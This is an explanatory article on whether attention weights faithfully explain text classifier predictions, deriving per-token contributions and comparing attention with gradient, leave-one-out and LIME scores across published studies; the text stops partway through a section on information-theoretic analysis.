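# Attention Weights as Explanations of Text Classifiers

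## What attention weights are and what it would mean for them to explain a prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" to a film review, a topic to a news article, or a diagnosis to a hospital discharge summary. Many neural classifiers contain an attention layer, which condenses the text into one vector by taking a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The attention weights are the weights in that sum. They are never negative and add up to 1. Because each weight corresponds to a token, researchers often display the text as a heatmap, with each word shaded according to its weight, and readers take the darkest words as the reason for the label.

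*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives a typical example from a film review. The reviewer wondered after 15 minutes whether to leave the theater or go to sleep, and ends by calling the film a waste of time. The classifier outputs 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and "waste" has the highest attention weight. Whether the model labelled the review negative because of that word depends on how it used the weight.

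Attention began in machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this made long sentences harder to translate, so they had the model compute a new weighted sum over all the source positions for each word it produced. They also plotted the weights and interpreted them as showing which source words had mattered for each translated word.

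Researchers brought that reading to classification along with the attention mechanism. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, shaded Yelp reviews by weight and wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. A paper on news articles, *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017), contrasted such networks with black-box methods. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, list further examples, including image captioning models and models that assign medical codes to clinical notes. They say the weights are appealing as explanations because they link the input to the rest of the network and are adjusted for the task during training.

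### The recurrent classifier

Given a text of T tokens, the model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are vectors that it learned or that came from earlier training. Jain and Wallace mostly use embeddings of 300 numbers. At this stage, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs.

An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states, one vector h_t for each position t. The usual encoder in this literature is a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM). It consists of two recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and update a running state. One reads the text forward and the other reads it backward, and the model concatenates their states at position t to form h_t, so h_t can depend on every token in the text. Bahdanau and colleagues expected h_t to mostly reflect the words nearest t, because recurrent networks represent recent inputs better.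 Yang and colleagues use the same layout with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have no separate memory cell.

The attention layer gives each hidden state a score:

e_t = v · tanh(W h_t + b)

The matrix W and the vectors b and v are learned during training, then stay the same for every text. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and the dot product with v reduces the result to a single score. Yang and colleagues describe their version of v as a fixed query, roughly "what is the informative word". In tasks with two texts, such as question answering, the score also depends on a vector Q that represents the question, and Jain and Wallace write the score as v · tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q). Both forms are called additive attention.

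A softmax turns the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_s exp(e_s)

Suppose the text is "what a waste" and the scores are 0.5, 0 and 2. The weights are then 0.16, 0.10 and 0.74. If the score of "waste" goes up, the weights of the other two words fall even though their scores stay the same, because the weights must sum to 1. For the same reason, the average weight is smaller in a longer text. Sentences in one of Jain and Wallace's sentiment datasets average 19 tokens, so a weight of 0.05 is about average. Hospital summaries in their anemia dataset average 2,188 tokens, so a weight of 0.05 would be more than a hundred times the average.

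The model multiplies each hidden state by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to a linear output layer:

h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t

ŷ = σ(θ · h_α)

Here θ is a learned vector and θ · h_α is the logit, the score for a class before it becomes a probability. With two classes, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps a logit of 0 to 0.5 and a logit of −4.6 to about 0.01, the output for the film review. With more classes, the model computes one logit per class and applies a softmax to them.

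Training adjusts all of these parameters together, only to raise the probability of the correct label. The training data doesn't specify which words should get large weights. If the weights do mark the words that matter, it is because this helped the model predict the labels.

The weight α_t multiplies the hidden state h_t, but the heatmap shows it on the word at position t. The person who draws the heatmap assigns the weight to the word, and can make other choices too. For example, Yang and colleagues' network has two attention layers, one that combines words into sentence vectors and one that combines sentences into a document vector. For their pictures, they multiply each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight, so that prominent words in unimportant sentences stay visible. The shade of each word therefore represents a quantity that the model never uses.

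### The transformer classifier

A recurrent classifier applies attention once, near the end. A transformer has no recurrent network and uses attention to move information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture for translation, and it too mentioned interpretability as a possible side benefit of attention.

At each position the model computes three vectors from the current vector there, using three learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value vector v (unrelated to the v in the additive score). The weight that position i gives to position j comes from comparing the query at i with the key at j:

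α_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_k)

The new content for position i is the sum Σ_j α_ij v_j. Each query and key vector has d_k dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by √d_k because they suspected that dot products grow large when d_k is large, pushing the softmax into a region where gradients are tiny and learning stalls. Every position has its own query, so a text of n tokens has an n × n table of weights in which each row adds up to 1. The recurrent classifier has only a single list of n weights.

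One such computation is called a head. A layer contains several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and the model joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more learned matrix. It then adds the layer's input to the result. This residual connection lets the vector at a position pass to the next stage without going through attention. Next, a small feed-forward network with its own residual connection processes each position separately. The resulting vectors are the input to the next layer, so from the second layer on, the vector at the position of "waste" may already hold information from the rest of the review, much as a BiLSTM's hidden state does.

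The best-known transformer for classification is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it on unlabelled text, mainly to fill in missing words, and then fine-tuned it for each task on labelled examples. Fine-tuning changes all the parameters, including those that produce the attention weights. BERT puts a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input and another, [SEP], at the end of each segment. Neither corresponds to a word in the text. To classify a text, the model takes the vector at [CLS] after the last layer, which has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT-base, and feeds it to a linear output layer with one row of weights per class. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) still uses this method as its baseline and tries to improve on it by drawing on other tokens and layers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes BERT classification in the same terms.

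BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for every text. For a 100-token input, that is 1.44 million weights, compared with 100 in the recurrent classifier. A heatmap shows one number per word, so someone has to pick a layer, a head and a row, or find a way to combine them, and the architecture does not determine which choice is right.

### Importance scores

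An importance score is a number meant to express how much an input token influenced a prediction. People who read an attention heatmap as an explanation are using attention weights as importance scores. These scores need little extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway. The two standard alternatives are gradient scores and leave-one-out scores.

A gradient score measures how fast the output changes when a token's input changes by a small amount. Formally, a token enters the model as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word that is present and 0 everywhere else. Jain and Wallace take the derivative of the output with respect to that 1 and drop the sign:

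g_t = |∂ŷ / ∂x_tw|, where w is the word at position t

In a model with an attention layer, slightly changing a word affects the output both directly through the hidden states and indirectly through the attention weights, which are computed from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace hold the weights fixed because they want to measure how the output responds to a word while the word keeps the weight shown in the heatmap. This choice is defensible, but letting the derivative run through the attention layer as well will generally give a different score for the same word.

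To compute a leave-one-out score, the researcher deletes one token, runs the model again on the shorter text and records how much the output changes. If deleting "waste" changed the output for the film review from 0.01 to 0.21 (an invented figure), the word's score would be 0.20. The model recomputes the attention weights in each run, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether to hold them fixed. This takes one extra run per token, or more than two thousand runs for an average hospital summary in the anemia dataset.

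Neither score is ground truth about which words mattered, and Jain and Wallace warn against treating such measures that way. The gradient describes a tiny change that no real text can undergo, since a word is either present or absent. Leave-one-out scores can miss words that have similar effects. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", deleting either one may change the output very little, even though the two together decided the label. Still, both scores have a definite meaning in terms of the model's output, whereas an attention weight is an intermediate quantity that has no such meaning until someone works out how it affects the logit.

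### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An explanation can be one without being the other. Highlighting "waste" in the film review is plausible because most people would have picked the same word, but whether it is faithful depends on how the model made its prediction.

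To show the harm in confusing plausibility with faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never followed, and they think this may be the worst case. For the same reason, they want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that anyone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This holds for ordinary trained classifiers, but not when researchers build a model whose workings they know and check explanations against it.

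An explanation can also help people do better work without showing how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the right predictions more often and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

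The main question about attention weights is whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others, and such claims can be false. Attention is part of the model, whereas many other explanations come from a separate procedure applied afterwards. Some researchers have called attention "inherently interpretable" for this reason, but Jacovi and Goldberg answer that this is itself a claim and needs the same tests as any other.

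Since nobody can look up a model's true reasoning, every test leans on some assumption about it. Jacovi and Goldberg find that researchers have relied on these:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method that gives different accounts of two such models is then unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar too.
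- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Heatmaps depend on the last of these assumptions, and the phrase "not good" is a problem for it because what "good" contributes depends on the word before it. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions without endorsing them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disagreed with Jain and Wallace about whether very different weights behind the same prediction count against attention as an explanation. Their disagreement was partly about which assumption to test and partly about what "explanation" should mean.

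Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that leaves out most of the computation, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method could then be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

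### Measures of difference and agreement

Experiments on these questions compare outputs, sets of weights and rankings of words, and a few measures recur.

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities between two output distributions, and ranges from 0 to 1. If the class probabilities go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), the TVD is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. With two classes, it is the size of the change in either class's probability.

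Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two distributions are, and researchers use it mostly to compare two sets of attention weights α and β over the same tokens. With m as the average of the two sets,

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α‖m) + ½ KL(β‖m), where KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no token has nonzero weight in both. For a text of two tokens, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a JSD of 0.37. JSD doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so moving all the weight from "awful" to "dreadful" gives the same 0.69 as moving it from "awful" to "the".

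Rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the tokens, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose attention ranks three words as "waste", "movie", "the", and the gradient ranks them as "waste", "the", "movie". Kendall's tau is the number of word pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. In this example it is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Spearman's rho is based on the difference between each word's two ranks, and here it is 0.5. Tau counts every pair of words equally, so in a long text the order of hundreds of words that hardly matter can affect it more than the order of the few that do.

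## What a weight contributes to the output of a classifier with one attention layer

In the recurrent classifier, the weighted average and the dot product with θ are both linear, so taking the dot product at each position first and averaging afterwards gives the same logit:

θ · h_α = θ · Σ_t α_t h_t = Σ_t α_t s_t, where s_t = θ · h_t

The number s_t is the logit the model would output if position t had all the weight. With the actual weights, position t adds α_t s_t to the logit. A heatmap shows only α_t, which is never negative, so it gives neither the direction nor the size of a position's effect. *RETAIN* (2016), an early attention model that makes medical predictions from a patient's past visits, instead computes each variable's contribution by multiplying attention weights by output weights. Its paper warns that the visit weight alone shows which visit was influential "but not why".

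### A four-word example

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the review "plot thin acting superb" and computes the weights and scores below (the numbers are invented). The last two columns give the result of erasing a word, which here means setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1.

| Word | α_t | s_t | α_t s_t | Logit without the word | Probability of "positive" without it |
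|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| thin | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 2.60 | 0.93 |
| acting | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| superb | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | −1.29 | 0.22 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 0.3, so the probability of "positive" is 0.57 and the model labels the review positive. The word "thin" pushes against this label, but a heatmap would show it darkest, and a reader would naturally take it as the main reason for the label. Erasing "thin" raises the probability to 0.93, whereas erasing "superb" lowers it to 0.22 and changes the label. Each erasure changes the probability by about 0.36.

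If z is the original logit, erasing position t and rescaling changes it by

α_t (z − s_t) / (1 − α_t)

The effect of erasing a word depends on how far s_t lies from the average, z, and not just on how large s_t is. Erasing a word with s_t equal to z would leave the logit unchanged, even if the word had a weight of 0.9. "Plot" contributes nothing to the sum, but it takes a tenth of the weight from the other words, so erasing it raises the logit slightly. In experiments on trained classifiers, Serrano and Smith found in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) that gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects of attention weights better than the size of the weights did. The decomposition suggests a reason, since the derivative of the logit with respect to α_t is s_t, which the heatmap omits.

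Because the weights add up to 1, the logit is an average of the scores and lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Ten mildly positive words don't add up to a strongly positive review unless the encoder raises their scores. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) uses this property in a proof about transformers without position information. When a text repeats a single word, averaging its identical vectors returns the same vector, so the output is the same for one "perfect" as for five, while a model that adds up a fixed score per word would give a different output each time. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on artificial texts with labels drawn from such an additive rule. The outputs of these transformers hardly changed as "perfect" was repeated more times.

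With more than two classes, each position has a separate score for each class, s_tc = θ_c · h_t, but only one weight, α_t. The word "goalkeeper" might count towards "sport" and against "politics", with the same α_t for both. A heatmap of the weights is therefore the same whichever class the reader wants explained.

### How many sets of weights give the same logit

The weights (0.55, 0.05, 0.40, 0) also give a logit of 0.3, since 0 − 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.3. "Thin" has lost nine tenths of its weight and "superb" all of it, and most of the weight is now on two words that hardly mattered before. The JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.34, about half the maximum. (A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but it can come as close as one likes.)

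Such alternatives are the normal case. A set of weights β over T tokens gives the same logit z if it meets two conditions:

Σ_t β_t = 1 and Σ_t β_t s_t = z

Each condition removes one dimension from the T unknowns, which leaves a set of dimension T − 2. The four-word review therefore allows two independent ways to move weight. One takes 0.01 from "thin" and 0.02 from "acting" and adds the total to "plot". The other takes 0.02 from "thin" and 0.01 from "superb" and also adds the total to "plot". Combining these moves, in either direction, produces every alternative, and the weight of "thin" can range from 0 to about 0.62.

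The weights must also stay non-negative. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) dealt with this condition for a transformer head in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough move in any permitted direction keeps them positive. For an output of d numbers and a text of T tokens, Brunner and colleagues found at least T − d − 1 free dimensions, or T − 2 for a single logit. In the single-logit case, the dimension rises to T − 1 if every s_t is the same, because all weights then give the same output. If one token has practically all the weight, there is little weight left to move, and some texts have no alternative weights that give the same output.

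An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the set has 177 dimensions. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that the model reduces 179 numbers to one, and say it is therefore no surprise that Jain and Wallace could find alternative weights for trained classifiers. With C classes, keeping all the probabilities fixed puts C − 1 conditions on the scores, so more classes leave less freedom, though the difference is small in a long text.

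The count assumes that the weights can be set freely. A real classifier computes them from the hidden states, using the same parameters for every text, so two positions with identical hidden states always get identical weights. Under the definition in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), alternative weights count only if the head's own computation can produce them. T − 2 therefore measures how much freedom the logit alone leaves in the weights. The freedom in a trained model depends on its parameters.

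### Attention scores and polarity scores

Since α_t and s_t are separate factors, they could in principle be unrelated. Whether high weights tend to fall on positions with large scores depends on training, which Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analysed by following the gradient updates. They call s_t the polarity score of a token. Its attention score a_t is the number that goes into the softmax, which in their main model is

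a_t = h_t · V / λ

where V is a learned vector and λ a scaling constant that the researcher chooses. They also let h_t be simply the word's embedding, with no recurrent encoder. Both scores then belong to the word itself and are the same in every text, whereas the attention weight depends on which other words are present.

The analysis assumes that each word is positive, negative or neutral. A positive or negative word occurs frequently only in texts of that class, while a neutral word occurs evenly in both. The analysis also assumes that the data are balanced and that swapping all the labels would give the same dataset with the words renamed. Under these assumptions, the polarity scores of positive words tend to rise during training, those of negative words tend to fall, and those of neutral words stay near zero.

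What happens to the attention scores follows from the derivative of the logit z with respect to a_t:

∂z / ∂a_t = α_t (s_t − z)

In a positive review, "superb" has a polarity score above the text's average, so raising its attention score raises the logit and reduces the error. In a negative review, "thin" has a polarity score below the average, so raising its attention score lowers the logit, which also reduces the error. Training therefore tends to raise the attention scores of both words. For neutral words, the effects in positive and negative reviews roughly cancel out. If training works as intended, a large weight marks a word strongly associated with some label, but only the polarity score shows which label.

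Another term in the update can disrupt this pattern by pushing the attention scores of positive and negative words apart. The direction depends on the sign of V · W (W is Sun and Lu's name for θ), and the term's relative size grows with λ. Sun and Lu tested the analysis on two sentiment datasets and two sets of newsgroup posts. They compared words that had more than three quarters of their occurrences in one class with words that occurred almost evenly in both. With λ = 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones, as predicted. With λ = 100, positive words had lower attention scores than neutral ones on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST, sentences from film reviews).

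Accuracy on SST fell only slightly, from 82.2% to 81.2%. With a large λ, the attention scores shrink and the weights become almost equal, so the model roughly averages the polarity scores, which were still good. Sun and Lu also tried a penalty that keeps V · W small. It generally made the attention scores readable again, even with a large λ, but did not significantly improve accuracy. So for this kind of model, good predictions are not evidence that the weights mark the important words.

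Even when the attention scores are sensible, the weights can mislead, because each word's weight depends on how its score compares with those of the other words in the text. In the test sentence "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, which means the model had learned to give them little weight. "Progress" had the least negative score, so it received the largest weight, and a heatmap would make it look like a key word.

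Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) used the same decomposition in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, but with a recurrent encoder, which Sun and Lu's main analysis leaves out. For each position, they computed the probability of the correct label if that position had all the weight. This is the sigmoid of s_t, with the sign of s_t reversed for negative texts. The position with the highest attention weight was among the top 5% by this measure in 60% of cases on IMDB, 63% on 20 Newsgroups, 48% on AG News and 25% on SST. Chance would give between 5% and 8%. The two factors are clearly but imperfectly related in trained models.

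Their explanation is that the model learns the scores first, while its weights are still nearly uniform, and then shifts weight towards positions that already favour the correct label. To support this, they trained models with the weights fixed at uniform, so that the scores formed without any help from attention. The highest attention weight of a normally trained model fell in the top 5% of these scores almost as often, in 53% of cases on IMDB and 65% on 20 Newsgroups.

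Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, prove a special case for the model without an encoder, keeping the output vector fixed. After one gradient step, each word's embedding has moved along the output vector roughly in proportion to how much more often the word occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. They then train only the vector that produces the attention scores. If its direction converges, the model ends up selecting every word that occurs in only one class, whether positive or negative, and possibly some irrelevant words. The proof requires each text to contain exactly one word that occurs in only one class, and all other words to be perfectly balanced between the classes. No real dataset meets these conditions, but plots from a two-layer model trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews showed a similar pattern.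 The result supports Sun and Lu's main point, including that attention weights don't show which class a word favours.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in one model

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) examines why explanation methods disagree, which comparing them on a trained network usually leaves unclear. It uses a transformer small enough to derive the explanations as formulas. The transformer has one layer with K heads, no residual connection and no feed-forward network. Each head computes its weights from the query at [CLS], and the output is the average over heads of a linear function of Σ_t α_t v_t. For a single head, s_t = θ · v_t and the decomposition above holds exactly.

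With several heads, a token contributes the average of α_t s_t over the heads. People who want one weight per token usually take the mean or the maximum of α_t, but neither gives the contribution. Suppose a token has weight 0.8 and score −1 in one of two heads, and weight 0.2 and score 4 in the other. Its mean weight is 0.5 and its maximum is 0.8, but it contributes nothing to the output because −0.8 and 0.8 cancel.

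The gradient of the output with respect to the embedding x_t has two parts. For one head, in the notation used here,

∇z = α_t W_vᵀ θ + α_t (s_t − z) W_kᵀ q / √d_k

where W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce the value and key vectors. The first part is the effect of the token through its value vector, and the second its effect through the attention weights. Both parts contain α_t, and Lopardo and colleagues see this as a partial reason why attention weights correlate with gradients. In the first part, W_vᵀ θ is the same for every token. Anyone who held the attention weights fixed and took the length of this gradient as the importance score would get exactly the attention ranking back, so the agreement would mean nothing. Jain and Wallace also hold the weights fixed, but they differentiate with respect to the word's entry in the vocabulary list. In this model that brings the word's own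 embedding into the score, which becomes |α_t s_t| times a factor common to all tokens, apart from the part of the embedding that encodes position.

Another common score, gradient times input, is the dot product of the full gradient with the embedding. By the formula above, it equals α_t s_t + α_t (s_t − z) a_t. In the four-word example, attention scores of 0, 1.61, 0 and 1.10 would produce the given weights. "Thin" then gets −2.85 and "superb" gets 2.42. Both signs are right, but "thin" has the larger magnitude even though "superb" makes the larger contribution to the logit (1.2 against −1.0).

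The third method is LIME, which replaces random subsets of words with a placeholder token, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. A word's coefficient in that linear model is its explanation. For one head, and a word that occurs once at position t, Lopardo and colleagues show that the coefficient is approximately

(3/2) (α_t s_t − α′_t s′_t)

where the primes mark the values for the placeholder at the same position. Apart from the constant, LIME recovers the word's contribution minus what the placeholder would contribute in its place. The choice of placeholder therefore matters. A word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a score near zero, however much it adds to the logit.

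This approximation assumes that all words in the text are distinct, that the text and the model's input window are long, and that no token's unnormalised weight exp(a_t) is far larger or smaller than the others. Under the last condition, each weight is small, so replacing one word hardly changes the rest. The four-word review is far from meeting these conditions because one word has half the weight, and rescaling matters a great deal there. The last condition also limits the paper's remark that a token with s_t = 0 loses its influence whatever its weight. The remark holds for the LIME formula, but if "plot" had a weight of 0.9, erasing it would multiply the logit by ten. The formula matched the official LIME software well on a 99-token IMDB review with repeated words, so the distinct-word assumption seems less important in practice.

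Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods offer more useful insight than attention weights alone, mainly because they take the output layer into account. In one of their example reviews, every method marks "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input show that it counts against a positive label. Their formulas support the conclusion for this model, and also show that someone with access to the model can compute α_t s_t directly instead of running LIME.

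### Where the decomposition stops holding

The decomposition is exact for the logit but not for the probability. Removing the 1.2 from "superb" without rescaling the other weights would lower the logit from 0.3 to −0.9 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.29. In a review with a logit of 5, removing the same 1.2 would lower the probability only from 0.99 to 0.98.

Splitting the output into a fixed score for each position also requires a linear output layer. Suppose a classifier instead passes the averaged vector through a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two positions have equal weights and one-number hidden states of −3 and 5, their average is 1, so the output is 1. Applying the rectifier to each position first gives 0 and 5, which average to 2.5. The positions no longer have fixed scores that average to the output, because what each one adds depends on the other. A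 researcher can still approximate the output layer by its slope at the current average, but the resulting contributions hold only for small changes.

The formula still holds with a recurrent encoder such as a BiLSTM, but s_t then depends on the surrounding words as well as the word at position t, so the score at "good" in "not good" may well be negative. Setting a weight to zero, as in the table, removes that position from the sum, but the word there may still affect the output through its neighbours' hidden states. Deleting the word from the text, as for a leave-one-out score, removes that effect too.

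Attention weights are even less directly related to the output when layers are stacked, because the weights in one layer change the vectors that the next layer uses to compute its own weights and values, and the model applies nonlinear functions between layers. Lopardo and colleagues give no formula for this case, but they trained a classifier with six layers of six heads and compared LIME with the average first-layer attention on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME coefficients. This is only one document, but the result is consistent with the weights carrying some information about the size of a word's contribution and none about its direction.

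Leemann and colleagues kept the form Σ_t α_t s_t, with one value and one importance score per token, and fitted both to the outputs of BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a text, the fitted model predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the best competing method. A weighted average of token scores can therefore describe a deep transformer fairly well near a given text. But the importance scores come from a fit that doesn't use the attention weights in any of the transformer's heads.

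## Whether attention weights agree with gradient and leave-one-out scores

If attention weights show how much each word influenced a prediction, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other importance scores. Jain and Wallace tested this in 2019 with gradient and leave-one-out scores. They trained classifiers on seven two-label datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST), whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets that may mention a bad reaction to a drug (ADR Tweets), newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), business or world news (AG News), and two sets of hospital summaries, one for diabetes and one for two types of anemia. They also used question-answering tasks and SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

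"Attention is not Explanation" compares two main encoders, a BiLSTM and one it calls "average". The average encoder passes each word's embedding through one linear layer and a rectifier, so each hidden state depends on a single word. Despite the name, the model still computes an attention-weighted sum of these hidden states. It performed about as well as the BiLSTM on the classification datasets but much worse on question answering.

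For each test text, Jain and Wallace computed the attention weights, the gradient scores with the weights held fixed, and the leave-one-out scores. A token's leave-one-out score is the TVD between the outputs with and without that token. They calculated Kendall's tau between the weights and each set of scores, over all the tokens in the text. The table gives the mean tau for the two classes in each dataset.

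| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, average encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| ADR Tweets | 20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
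| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

Without ties, two rankings with a tau of 0.40 order 70% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's weights and gradients agree on only 54% to 57% of pairs. Tau also varies a lot between texts, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on SST and 0.15 on 20 Newsgroups, so it was probably negative for a fair number of newsgroup posts. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports the same pattern for hospital notes, with a modest correlation for a BiLSTM and a higher one for a simple projection encoder.

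Jain and Wallace suggest that agreement is higher where a few words almost determine the label, as in ADR Tweets and Diabetes. Their figures support this only weakly. In the Diabetes data, the positive texts are the ones with such words, yet their tau is lower (0.38, against 0.47 for the negative texts).

### Significance and document length

Jain and Wallace also counted the texts in which the correlation was statistically significant. For the BiLSTM and gradients, it was significant in 58% to 59% of texts on SST, at least 99% on IMDB, and practically all of the hospital summaries. The mean tau is nearly the same on SST and IMDB, so these percentages alone don't show that attention is a much better guide to long documents.

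Significance only means that tau is unlikely to be zero, and a long text provides more evidence about that. If two rankings of n tokens are unrelated and have no ties, the standard deviation of tau is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

To be statistically significant at the 5% level, Kendall's tau must exceed about 0.33 in a 19-token sentence, 0.10 in a 179-token review and 0.03 in a 2,188-token hospital summary. In the hospital summary, two scores that ranked 52% of word pairs in the same order would meet that threshold. Jain and Wallace make the same point about their own counts, noting that a correlation tends to exist but is weak.

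### From the hidden state to the word

Jain and Wallace think the BiLSTM's low correlations arise because the model computes each weight from a hidden state that may reflect every word in the text, while the heatmap shows the weight on one word. The gradient formulas make the difference between the encoders clear. With the weights held fixed, the gradient score for word w at position t in the average encoder is

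g_t = σ′(z) · α_t · |θ · ∂h_t/∂x_tw|

Here σ′(z) is the slope of the sigmoid, which is the same for every word and so doesn't affect the ranking. The word can reach the output only through its own hidden state, and α_t multiplies everything it contributes. In a BiLSTM, the word can affect every hidden state:

g_t = σ′(z) · |Σ_u α_u θ · ∂h_u/∂x_tw|

α_t appears in only one of the T terms, so a word with a tiny weight can have a large score if it changes a neighbouring hidden state whose weight is large.

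The average encoder's attention weights correlate highly with gradient scores partly because the weight is a factor in the gradient score, as in Lopardo and colleagues' small transformer. The weight also has a real but predictable effect on leave-one-out scores, which partly explains their high correlation with attention. Deleting a word from this model leaves the other hidden states unchanged, so the earlier erasure formula, which also contains α_t, gives the exact change in the logit.

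In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation more directly. They trained BiLSTMs on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups and compared the same attention weights with two sets of importance scores, one for the input words and one for the hidden states. With gradients, the mean tau was 0.24 to 0.36 for words and 0.77 to 0.80 for hidden states. With leave-one-out scores, it was 0.17 to 0.35 for words and 0.49 to 0.79 for hidden states.

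The attention weights again agree with the hidden-state scores partly by construction, since α_t scales what each hidden state adds to the sum. But the model and the weights are the same in both comparisons, so the drop in agreement from hidden states to words must come from the step between them. Meister and colleagues also measured how evenly the words of a text influence a single hidden state, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The BiLSTMs scored 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST, so their hidden states mix information from many words.

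Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, can set many attention weights to exactly zero, which makes heatmaps look easier to read because only a few words are shaded. When sparsemax replaced softmax, the correlation between attention weights and gradient scores rose to 0.97 or 0.98 for hidden states but stayed between 0.25 and 0.45 for words. A sparse heatmap can therefore show almost perfectly which hidden states the model used and still be a poor guide to the words.

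### Information in the hidden states

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) reach a more favourable conclusion by studying only the hidden states. They measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They used most of Jain and Wallace's datasets and three types of encoder.

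They first rank the hidden states in each test text by attention weight, then group them by rank across the test set. For each group, they estimate the mutual information with the output, which measures how much the hidden states reveal about it. To do this, they sort the hidden states into 50 to 200 clusters and, for binary tasks, the output logits into five. Finally, they compare these estimates with the average attention weight at each rank, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts disagreements near the top more heavily.

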